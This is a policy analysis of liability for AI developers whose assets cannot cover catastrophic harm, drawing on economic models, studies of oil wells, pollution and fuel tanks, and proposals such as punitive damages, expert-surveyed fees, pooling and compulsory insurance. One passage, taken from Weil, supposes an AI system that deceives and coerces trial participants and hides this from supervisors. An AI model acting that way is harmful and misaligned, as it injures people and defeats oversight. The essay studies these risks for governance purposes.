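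A developer's precautions can also benefit its competitors. If a developer finds a better way to test models, others can copy it. And a disaster at one company could damage the reputation of the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Each developer's precautions therefore protect the value of its competitors, who do not pay for them. A developer that expects a competitor to cause a disaster anyway has less to gain from being careful.

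The chance that an engineered virus could kill executives or their families adds almost nothing to their motive to take precautions in scenario C. One million deaths would be roughly one in 8,000 people worldwide. An executive who removed a 1 percent chance of such a pandemic would reduce her risk of dying by about one in 800,000, which is worth $18 at the official value of $14.2 million per death.

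Removing a 1 percent chance of human extinction, by contrast, would be worth $142,000 to the same executive on the official scale, and probably far more to someone rich. Personal fear is therefore strongest for extinction, where liability fails completely because nobody could collect damages. But an executive thinking only of herself counts one life out of about eight billion, so this incentive still falls far short of the total harm. Competition weakens it further. If five developers create equal shares of the danger, one that halves its own share reduces everyone's risk by only a tenth.

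Fear also works only if executives believe the danger is real, and the overconfident founders Trout worries about may not believe it. In an earlier paper on nuclear power, Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because they hesitate least. Underestimating the risk can weaken precautions as much as being unable to pay. If a developer with $1.5 trillion to lose thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is, it will act as if it had only $150 billion to lose. It would spend $0.4 billion a year on care, and the remaining risk would be 33 times the best level. Even if a developer could pay for all of scenario C, the same mistake would leave the risk at ten times the best level.

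Customers can make a company careful when they are the ones in danger. Suppose one chatbot costs $20 a month and its mistakes cost the average user another $5, while a safer one costs $22 and its mistakes cost $1. Users who know the risks will choose the safer one because it costs them $23 in total instead of $25, so its maker has a reason to be careful even if nobody can sue. Shavell's survey shows that this depends on users being able to judge each company's product. If they know only how risky chatbots are on average, they will buy the cheaper one, and no company can charge more for being safer.

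If the harm falls on strangers, customers will choose the $20 chatbot even if they know the risks perfectly. Customers might abandon a developer after a catastrophe, but that is one reason its shares would become worthless, so adding it would double-count the loss.

### Would a ceiling above $200 billion make any difference?

Trout proposes limiting what AI developers owe after a catastrophe and argues that a limit far above $200 billion is "unlikely to yield greater care taken, but simply lower activity levels". He gives no calculation, but reasons that spending on safety against rare, extreme accidents probably doesn't rise much when the stakes are higher.

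In Shavell's model, raising the amount a developer could lose increases its spending on precautions only slightly but greatly reduces the risk. Each tenfold increase in that amount adds only $2.3 billion a year to spending, yet makes the accident ten times less likely. Going from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion adds $2.0 billion a year and cuts the risk by 87 percent. With the curve that has faster diminishing returns, it adds $2.5 billion and cuts the risk by 63 percent. Judged by spending alone, the extra liability might seem to achieve little for its size, as Trout argues.

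Trout would be right if nobody knew how to reduce the risk further after a developer had spent the first $0.7 billion on precautions. A developer with more to lose could then respond only by building or releasing less. This may be nearly true of some dangers, such as losing control of a system much more capable than its makers, for which researchers do not yet have reliable safeguards. But developers could also spend money on research into better safeguards. Less activity could also be a good result, since a developer with only $200 billion at stake would release models whose risks far outweigh their benefits.

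Judging how strongly real companies respond to incentives requires evidence from other industries, because the model can't determine it. But the model doesn't support the idea that incentives stop mattering at $200 billion.

If a developer has only $200 billion, raising the legal limit above that amount would matter only if someone else, such as an insurer, had to cover the difference and charged the developer according to the risk.

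## Do firms in other industries take less care when they cannot pay?

Studies of oil wells, factories and underground fuel tanks suggest that firms take less care when they can avoid paying for harm. After Texas made oil and gas companies guarantee some of their cleanup costs, companies leaving the industry abandoned 65 percent fewer wells per lease. After the US Supreme Court gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup bills, the subsidiaries' toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent. These results are much weaker evidence about AI catastrophes, because they concern common harms that cost thousands or millions of dollars.

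The better studies use a change in the law that altered how much some firms could lose but did not affect similar firms. Comparing rich firms with poor ones would not be a fair test, because poor firms may also have older equipment or worse managers.

### Making drillers guarantee their cleanup costs

An unplugged oil or gas well can leak methane and pollute groundwater after it stops producing. Plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan and the state has to plug it.

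A 2001 Texas law required every operator to post a bond or similar guarantee. With a bond, another company promises to pay the state up to a set amount if the operator abandons its obligations. That company charges the operator a fee, which is higher if the operator is short of money or has a poor safety record. The requirement took effect as operators renewed their licenses over the year from March 2002.

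*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the changes that followed. Among companies leaving the industry, orphan wells per lease fell by 65 percent overall and by 76 percent for the smallest four-fifths of firms. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 percent overall and by 33 percent for the smaller firms. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. The largest drillers' violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Shavell's theory predicts this pattern, because the largest firms could already pay for most of the damage they might do.

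Violations and blowouts fell partly because firms took more care and partly because bad operators left. In the year the bond requirement took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from 17 percent the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7 percent. Small firms also produced about 5 percent less once they had bonds, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

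The main weakness is that the law applied to the whole state, so something else in Texas at the time could have caused part of the improvement. Boomhower reviewed the state's other rule changes from 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51 percent, but Louisiana has far fewer operators and keeps less detailed records.

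The bonds changed behavior even though they cover only a small part of the cost. In fiscal year 2015, bonds from bankrupt companies paid for less than 16 percent of what Texas spent on plugging, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), by the campaign group Environment Texas. The government's auditor, GAO, found that bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018. That is about a tenth of the cost of a cheap plugging job. A small bond may still drive out the worst operators if nobody will sell them one at a price they can afford. But the remaining operators still have a reason to abandon wells that are expensive to plug, and Texas had more than 6,000 orphaned wells in 2020.

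### Giving parent companies more protection

The Bestfoods ruling of 1998, which limits when a parent company is liable for a subsidiary's pollution, changed the law in only part of the United States. Under the federal Superfund law, the government can make the owner or operator of a contaminated site pay to clean it up. Before the ruling, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others already protected parents unless there were grounds to disregard the subsidiary's status as a separate legal entity. The protection that parents gained from the ruling was therefore almost entirely for plants in states under the first group of courts.

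Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study plants belonging to about 7,000 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. They compared plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but were in different parts of the country. In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants where parents had gained protection, relative to the others. There was no clear change in emissions into air and water, which Superfund cleanups mostly don't cover, or in ground emissions from plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling.

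The change in liability made the affected plants less careful, but their output and employment did not measurably change. They were 15 to 17 percent less likely to improve their production processes in ways that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. This weakens Trout's argument that raising AI developers' liability above $200 billion would mainly make them do less, instead of making them more careful. But preventing ground pollution often means buying equipment whose cost doesn't depend on output, and the same may not be true of AI safety.

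The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, the ones most likely to leave a cleanup unpaid. It was about three times as large when the parent was closer to financial distress. Publicly traded parents also showed an increase, of around 17 percent. Akey and Appel suspect that executive pay is part of the reason, because the effect was strongest where executives gained most from volatile share prices.

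These figures can be sensitive to how researchers treat zeros, because nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground emissions. But Akey and Appel found a similar increase, 7.5 to 9.6 percent, when they looked only at plants that were already polluting the ground. The plants also report their own emissions, although the government audits some reports and can punish false ones. The comparisons between healthy and distressed companies are less reliable than the main result, because the plants in those groups also differed in other ways.

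Studies of financial risk are more divided. Akey and Appel cite several in which troubled firms took more risks with their lenders' money, and others that contradict this, including a 2016 study by the economist Erik Gilje, which found that firms reduced the risk of their investments as they approached financial distress. But lenders can write limits on risk into their contracts, an option that people living near a landfill don't have. The evidence on pollution is therefore more relevant to victims of an AI accident.

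### Passing the danger to smaller companies

A company can also protect its wealth by leaving dangerous work to a firm with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this in industries where exposure at work can cause disease many years later, so a small company can close before its workers fall ill and sue. Liability for such diseases grew in the early 1970s, and Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that companies' efforts to avoid it increased the number of small US corporations by roughly 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

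That is a very large effect, and the evidence for it is indirect. Small companies could have multiplied in dangerous industries for other reasons, and counting them does not show whether they were less careful than the large companies they replaced.

Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found only partial support for this idea. They studied accidental pollution as states adopted strict liability for it. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe overall, but this result appeared only when the analysis accounted for the fact that states with many spills may be more likely to adopt strict liability.

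The newest study, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year. Wells that brought in little money changed hands most often, and they tended to go to firms with low revenue. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The gap was about 9 points between wells that went from a large firm to a small one and wells that a large firm kept.

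Large firms may sell old wells to small firms because small firms have lower costs and can keep the wells running at a profit for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production, which fits this explanation. But large firms may also be selling wells to avoid paying to plug them. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because owners choose which wells to sell, and they may prefer to get rid of the ones that would cost most to plug.

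### Charging for the risk

Underground fuel tanks provide a test of whether firms become careless when someone else covers their damages at a price that doesn't depend on their risk. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required the owners of these tanks, mostly gas stations, to carry at least $1 million of insurance or join a state fund with similar coverage. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged a small flat fee regardless of how likely a tank was to leak. Such programs typically charged $100 per tank a year.

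Michigan's fund became insolvent, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One insurer's prices in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them.

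Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks before and after the switch. The number of sites with a leak each year fell from 6.5 to 2.6 per 100 in Michigan, and from 5.2 to 2.8 in Illinois, which kept its fund. Michigan's rate fell by 1.5 per 100 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's earlier rate. Yin and colleagues estimated that the switch prevented 3,000 to 4,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

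About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open, where owners removed more of their old tanks. The other half came from sites that eventually closed, because Michigan's owners closed the leakiest ones sooner.

The estimate may be too high because Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If Michigan's leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 sites. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 0.9 leaks per 100 sites each year, or roughly 2,000 over the eight years. Installation dates were also missing for 53 percent of the tanks in Illinois, and nobody had collected data on what owners spent to prevent leaks. Yin and colleagues wanted others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

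Owners had similar coverage under both systems, so the study does not directly test what happens when firms can't pay. It does support Shavell's claim that insurance can improve prevention if the insurer can observe precautions and set premiums based on them.

### Do these results apply to AI developers?

The harms in these studies are tiny compared with an AI catastrophe, and far more common:

| Harm | How common | Typical cost |
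|---|---|---|
| Abandoned, unplugged well | About 2.1 million in the United States | $20,000 to $180,000 |
| Fuel tank leak | 6.5 a year per 100 sites in Michigan, 1990 to 1994 | $125,000 |
| Site on the Superfund priority list | More than 1,300 | $43 million |
| Scenario C | None caused by AI so far | $5 trillion |

The companies also differ greatly in size. The smallest fifth of Texas producers each had less than $27,000 of revenue a year, about what Anthropic took in every 13 seconds in the third quarter of 2026. But a developer with $200 billion could pay only 4 percent of the damages in scenario C, the same share that a well owner with $800 could pay of a $20,000 plugging bill. The size of AI developers is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the evidence from small firms.

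The Texas results probably exaggerate how careless the most valuable developers would be, because most small drillers have no valuable business to protect, while Anthropic's shareholders could lose more than $1 trillion. The pollution results are a closer match because they cover large, publicly traded companies, which responded more strongly than the rest. But the response was also stronger at companies closer to financial distress, which suggests there is more reason to worry about a developer that is running out of cash than about Alphabet.

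It is harder to adjust for the rarity of AI catastrophes. Blowouts are among the rarer accidents in these studies, yet before the Texas law there was almost one a month for every 100 active rigs. A rig's yearly chance of a blowout was nearly 200 times the illustrative chance of scenario C. Managers who see accidents every year know roughly how much damage carelessness does, but no AI developer has seen a catastrophe. Overconfident founders can therefore ignore the danger more easily, and making their companies able to pay might improve safety less than it did in Texas.

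Nuclear power would be a more natural comparison, since its worst accidents are rare and extremely expensive. But the Price-Anderson Act covers every commercial reactor in the United States, so there are none without its protection to compare them with.

The studies can't confirm the size of the effect in Shavell's model either, where scenario C was 25 times as likely as it should be when the developer had $200 billion. The largest change in these studies is the 76 percent fall in orphan wells per lease among small firms, from a rate about four times as high before the law. But bonds covered only part of the cost, so the gap between those firms and firms that could pay in full may have been larger. To predict how developers would respond, researchers would also need to know how much more each firm stood to lose after the law changed, and none of these studies measured that consistently.

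The gains from insurance priced by risk probably carry over better to ordinary AI failures than to catastrophes. An insurer can judge a fuel tank by its age and material because it has seen thousands of leaks. It could eventually learn from similar experience which AI agents tend to delete customers' files, but not which models are likely to help cause a pandemic. Insurance also worked partly by closing the worst sites, but there are only a few leading AI developers. Still, a developer could withdraw a risky model without closing, just as a gas station owner can dig up an old tank and stay open.

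The sale of old wells may be the most useful warning for AI, because many of the sellers could have afforded to plug them. A company with little money couldn't afford to train a frontier model, but it could afford to run one. A rich developer could license its model to a small company that uses it to control power stations or design viruses for research. If something went wrong, the developer might argue that the small company was responsible, and victims who couldn't prove otherwise could recover only what the small company had.

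## Can liability be redesigned to cover the missed share?

Liability could cover most of the expected harm in scenarios A to C if developers had to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happened. Large punitive damages after smaller accidents could cut the missed share from 79 percent to as little as 11 percent, though the share would still be 95 percent if scenario D is included. A government fee could in principle cover everything, but nobody knows how large it should be. Pooling developers' money or making them buy insurance would cover much less.

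The table shows the share of expected harm that developers would never pay for, in advance or afterwards. It assumes the same illustrative probabilities as before and a developer with $200 billion.

| Arrangement | Missed share, A to C | Missed share, A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays what it has | 79% | 99% |
| It also has $20 billion of insurance | 78% | 99% |
| Competitors raise the total to $1 trillion | 66% | 98% |
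| Punitive damages up to nine times ordinary damages | 44% | 97% |
| Punitive damages limited only by the developer's money | 11% | 95% |
| A fee equal to the expected shortfall | 0% | 0% |

The last three rows are about deterrence. Victims of a later catastrophe would get no more than they would now unless someone had saved the money for them.

All of these arrangements would fail if a developer could escape responsibility by licensing its model to a company with few assets. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for US states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm their models cause. Trout would go further and make the developer's liability exclusive, so that victims could sue nobody else. That would simplify lawsuits and let insurers commit more money to each developer. But it could lower the maximum victims could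 collect if a richer company, such as Microsoft, had been selling the model.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) wants courts to charge for catastrophic risk when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

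The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. That is a huge windfall, and Weil has suggested that legislators could divert part of such awards to a fund for AI safety.

The $2 billion award is too small if the developer might never have faced a lawsuit. Suppose the clinical trial had a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong. A developer deciding whether to deploy the system would then expect to pay $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk. For the expected payment to equal the whole risk, the jury would have to award $20 billion.

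Weil's general formula can make this correction. He gives it in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

Here *S* is one victim's punitive damages, *N* is the expected harm that nobody could collect, *CP* is the victim's ordinary damages and *CT* is all the payable harm the developer should have expected. In the clinical trial with a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, *CT* is $1 million, which produces the $20 billion total needed to make the developer pay for the full risk. But Weil also says that estimating *CT* just requires adding up the harm the system actually did, which would make it $10 million and bring the total back down to $2 billion.

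The last part of the formula gives more weight to accidents whose prevention would also help prevent a catastrophe. *EP* is an elasticity, which measures how much precautions reduce the catastrophic risk relative to the victim's expected harm. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. *EA* is the average elasticity for all the payable harms.

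Suppose a developer owes $10 million to people its model deceived and another $10 million to people harmed by its arithmetic mistakes. If the elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for arithmetic mistakes, $2 billion of punitive damages is split five to one, with $1.67 billion going to the deceived group and $0.33 billion to the other. The developer therefore gains five times as much from preventing deception as from preventing arithmetic mistakes.

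### How much could punitive damages cover?

All of the expected harm missed in scenarios A to C, $2.4 billion a year, comes from scenario C. If A and B count as near misses, courts could try to collect that amount through punitive damages when they occur. A and B add up to $0.55 billion of expected harm a year, so courts would have to add about $4.36 of punitive damages to each dollar of ordinary damages. The developer could pay the $54 billion it would then owe in scenario A, but in scenario B it would owe about $805 billion, four times what it has.

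Courts could award more of the punitive damages in scenario A. A developer with $200 billion could pay at most $190 billion in punitive damages in A and $50 billion in B. Weighted by the probability of each scenario, those payments average $2.05 billion a year and leave $0.35 billion uncovered, which is the 11 percent in the table.

Current US law would not allow awards as large as the one in Weil's clinical trial example, which is 200 times the ordinary damages. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that judges could change the rules on recklessness but probably won't. He puts more hope in legislation, which would also give companies the fair warning that the Constitution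 requires.

Even without a legal limit, punitive damages would cover very little of the expected harm from scenario D. The scenario adds $50 billion of expected harm a year, so a developer with $200 billion would have to lose everything in a near miss about once every four years to pay for it. Punitive damages let courts take the developer's money more than once, on average, for each catastrophe, but they don't remove the payment ceiling.

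Within those limits, the effect on precautions could be large. Suppose, as before, that A, B and C have yearly chances of 20, 6 and 1 percent without precautions and that spending on care reduces all three equally. If awards were as large as the developer could pay, it would spend $4.0 billion a year on care instead of $2.6 billion, and the remaining risk would be 1.1 times the best level instead of 4.7 times.

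### Would the right cases reach court?

Trout objects that accidents related to a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. If scenario A were ten times less likely, punitive damages could only reduce the missed share for A to C from 81 percent to 70 percent. Weil replies in the AXRP interview that his plan doesn't need many near misses, or even any, as long as developers expect that one would probably come before a catastrophe. But he agrees that the plan works badly if they don't expect this.

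A developer might also prevent near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, it could train a model never to deceive patients without making it less useful to someone designing a virus. Weil's formula partly counters this, because making payable accidents half as likely doubles the punitive damages for each one that remains. The formula stops helping once the award reaches the most the developer can pay, or once no payable accidents are left.

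The economists Chen and Hua studied a similar problem in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. They found that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can raise social welfare, and can lead companies to do the right research when that research reduces AI's general risk. But it can't produce fully efficient results when companies can aim research specifically at the extreme risk. This supports Weil's emphasis on precautions that reduce both ordinary and catastrophic risks, but also suggests that companies facing punitive damages will neglect precautions that only prevent catastrophes.

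Trout's other main worry is that courts would estimate the risks badly. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. Experts could use test results to testify about whether the model was capable of taking each route to a catastrophe and how likely it was to do so. The jury would then judge what a reasonable developer should have believed when it deployed the model.

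Near the payment ceiling, jury errors reduce what a developer pays on average, even if juries are as likely to guess too high as too low. This is an exception to Weil's further claim that such balanced errors matter little. If the right award is $150 billion, and juries award $50 billion half the time and $250 billion the other half, the average award is correct. But a developer with $200 billion pays only $125 billion on average, because it can't pay the larger award in full.

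Trout also thinks the prospect of an unpredictable award gives developers a noisy signal, and that they may see good lawyers as a less risky investment than safety. Legislation could specify in advance which risks they would have to pay for, but it couldn't make a jury's estimate predictable.

### A fee set by surveying experts

Trout would instead have developers pay the government before they train a model. Developers whose models used more than a certain amount of effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would have to join an AI Disaster Insurance Program. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on its expected uninsurable harm.

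In Shavell's model, an accurate fee leads a developer to take the best level of care. A developer with $200 billion that faced only scenario C and took no precautions would owe a fee of $48 billion a year for the $4.8 trillion of harm it couldn't pay for. The best level of care, which costs $3.9 billion a year, would cut the fee to just under $1 billion. The developer would therefore choose that level, as it would if it could pay for the whole catastrophe.

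Even a poor estimate would help. If experts always put the chance of an accident at a tenth of its true value, the developer would act as if it had $680 billion to lose. It would spend $1.9 billion on care, and the remaining risk would be about 7 times the best level instead of 25 times. The fee would also affect developers who think a catastrophe is impossible, because it would be based on other people's estimates of the risk.

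Trout wants the government to estimate how much harm each disaster would do, and experts to estimate how likely it is. Some of those experts would work for developers, which know the most about their models but want low fees. To get honest answers, he proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004.

Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether a disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. On average, the experts predict that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. One part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

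- yes: ln(40 ÷ 25) = 0.47
- no: ln(60 ÷ 75) = −0.22

The experts who said yes therefore earn a bonus. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions about the other answers.

This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will expect other experts to have seen them too, and will expect people who haven't to underestimate how many are worried. So she expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common. This reasoning works only if she thinks most others are also answering honestly.

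Developers might still lie to lower their fees. Trout suggests making the rewards very large or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. But if a developer's answers affected only its competitors' fees, it might exaggerate the danger to raise their costs. Trout would also fill most of the panel with independent experts, fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers. Participants wouldn't be allowed to run their own survey just beforehand, because they would then predict from its results instead of from what they privately knew.

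A bigger weakness is that honest experts can be wrong. The forecasters in the existing surveys were presumably sincere, but the fee would depend heavily on whose estimate of scenario D was used. With the skeptics' estimate for D and the usual probability for C, the expected shortfall is about $10 billion a year. With the worried experts' estimate for D, it is about $1,450 billion, far more than all the leading developers earn.

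To make developers more careful, the fee must also depend on how careful each one is. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute and gives the example of asking how likely a disaster is "for an AI trained on compute x". That would discourage large training runs, but a developer that improved its safeguards would pay the same. Trout criticizes the old nuclear indemnity fees for this flaw. He also mentions individualized fees, so he may intend the survey to assess each developer separately.

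Weil makes a related argument against taxing AI risk. A tax works for carbon emissions because every ton does about the same damage. Two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks, and he thinks nobody can measure the difference reliably before something goes wrong.

Trout would use the fees to support safety research, which developers underfund because competitors can copy the results. The government would add more money to projects that more developers support, through a method called quadratic financing. It would add nothing if one developer gave $4 million to a project, but $12 million if four developers gave $1 million each. The research could make precautions cheaper, which increasing damages would not do directly.

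### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

Trout designed the fee for risks too large to insure. For catastrophes insurers might cover, he proposes a plan modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to insure the difference.

Suppose the cap is $500 billion and a developer with $200 billion buys $300 billion of coverage. The missed share for scenarios A to C would fall from 79 percent to 74 percent. If the insurer adjusted its price to the developer's precautions, the developer would act as if it had $500 billion to lose. In the version of Shavell's model with only scenario C, the developer would spend $1.6 billion on care, and the remaining risk would be 10 times the best level.

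The $300 billion of coverage would be hard to find, because it is 15 times what Trout thinks insurers will sell to one company. The plan also leaves all damage above the cap to the government. Weil thinks that made more sense for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the largest harms. To address this, Trout proposes combining the cap with the government fee, which would charge for those harms in advance.

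### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever damages the responsible developer could not. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that cover the customers of failed insurance companies. Riskier developers would pay a larger share.

Pooling the cash of the seven companies compared earlier would raise the lower payment ceiling at most fivefold, to about $1 trillion. The companies could pay more over several years. Their combined market value of about $14 trillion exceeds the damages in scenario C, but the catastrophe could destroy much of that value.

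Pooling doesn't directly increase what the developer responsible for a catastrophe stands to lose. If it has $200 billion, it loses $200 billion with or without a pool, so in Shavell's model it still spends only $0.7 billion a year on care. Any improvement has to come from competitors, who would now lose money because of its carelessness.

Suppose there are five developers with $200 billion each. If one of them spends $0.7 billion a year on care, it has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing scenario C, which would cost the other four $800 billion. Halving that chance would take another $0.7 billion a year and save the other four a total of $2 billion a year in expected losses, so they should be happy to pay for it together. But each would save only $0.5 billion, so none would pay for it alone.

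Friedman thinks developers would solve this by negotiating safety agreements, sharing tools and paying for outside audits. They could also insure one another, as many large US law firms do even though they compete for clients. He would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary. If the five could make and enforce a perfect agreement, each would spend $2.3 billion a year on care, and the remaining risk would be 5 times the best level instead of 25 times.

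The pool could also make developers less careful if it paid too early. If competitors paid all damages beyond the first $100 billion, the developer responsible would keep its other $100 billion. In Shavell's model, it would then spend nothing on precautions. Friedman's simplest solution is to use the pool only after the developer runs out of money. He is reluctant to insist on this, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous company. He suggests that a developer kept in business could repay its competitors over time, which would restore much of its incentive to be careful.

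Friedman points out that the public already bears the cost of such carelessness. Under his plan, competitors would bear more of it, and would watch a developer more closely the more reckless they thought it was. That is a good argument for pooling, but it assumes competitors can see what happens inside each other's laboratories and intervene.

The way the pool divides costs among developers could weaken it too. Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by compute, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. Alphabet could therefore owe more than a smaller, more careless developer because it sells more. Alphabet might respond by moving Gemini into a subsidiary with little money. Moonshot's share would also be hard to collect under American law.

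### Requiring money or insurance in advance

A government could instead forbid companies from taking large risks unless they have enough money or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these two rules. Minimum asset requirements keep out the companies with the least to lose, while compulsory insurance lets poorer companies take part if they pay a premium for the harm they might do.

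Shavell compares requiring minimum assets with requiring insurance, using an activity that has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 100 of harm, so the expected harm is 10. Some people would gain 15 from it and others only 5, so only the first group should take part. Requiring everyone to have assets of 50 keeps the second group out, because their expected damages would be at least 5. But it also excludes people who would gain 15 and have less than 50. Requiring insurance for the full 100 lets in people who would gain 15 if they can pay the premium of 10, and still keeps out those who would gain only 5.

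How insurance affects a policyholder's care depends on how much of that care the insurer can see. A person with $100,000 who might do $1 million of harm saves $100 in expected damages by reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. If he has $500,000 of insurance and the insurer notices the improvement, he saves about $500.

If the insurer can't observe a policyholder's precautions, insurance weakens his incentive to take care, partly because paying the premium leaves him with less to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 at stake, so he takes even less care than he would without insurance. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care, but may be worse if they can't.

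Requiring insurance can shut poorer people out of a worthwhile activity because they can't afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for companies, which can borrow against their future profits. An AI startup could borrow to pay the premium only if lenders expected it to make a profit and an insurer was willing to sell the policy.

Requiring every developer to have $200 billion would exclude Moonshot and most startups, but the missed share for the remaining developers would still be 79 percent. Requiring full coverage for scenario C would exclude every developer.

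### Should liability lead, or only supplement regulation?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that tort law should play a supporting role, partly because developers can be judgment-proof against very large harms. They call regulation the obvious remedy. Weil agrees about current law, but thinks punitive damages could overcome the problem and wants liability to be the main way of governing AI.

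Regulation has an advantage here because a government can punish a company for breaking a safety rule while the company can still pay. Suppose a regulator requires the best level of care against scenario C, and that care costs $3.9 billion a year. A developer with $200 billion would save about $2.3 billion a year by ignoring the rule and spending only $0.7 billion. If the regulator always caught violations, a fine slightly larger than that saving would make the developer comply. If the regulator caught half of them, the fine would have to be about $4.5 billion. Any of the richest developers could pay that, although it is more than a thousand times the largest fines in the state AI laws.

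This works for scenario D too, since nobody has to collect anything after the catastrophe. Chen and Hua similarly find that regulation can do better than liability for research aimed at extreme risks.

Weil's best reply is that to decide what to require, a regulator must estimate the danger, as a jury would, and also work out which precautions are worth their cost. He thinks developers are better placed to do this, and that strict liability would push them to look for new safeguards, while rules mostly enforce existing ones. But that incentive is weak for the harms in the missed share unless near misses are common or an accurate fee is in place.

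Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating or disclosing risks. That would undermine Weil's plan, because juries would need the results of those investigations to set punitive damages. Weil would hold developers responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew, but victims would still have to prove one or the other. Ramakrishnan concludes that the United States urgently needs regulation under which officials or independent experts check that developers are investigating risks properly.

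The two sides are closer on insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues think requiring a company to insure against more damage than it could pay for itself might help with large accidents, though they doubt insurers could cover the worst ones. Weil would have a regulator estimate the most harm a model could do and allow its release only if the developer had enough insurance or money of its own to cover that harm. He admits this is partly regulation. The regulator would decide which models could cause scenario C, and the rule would effectively ban those models until someone was willing to sell trillions of dollars of coverage.
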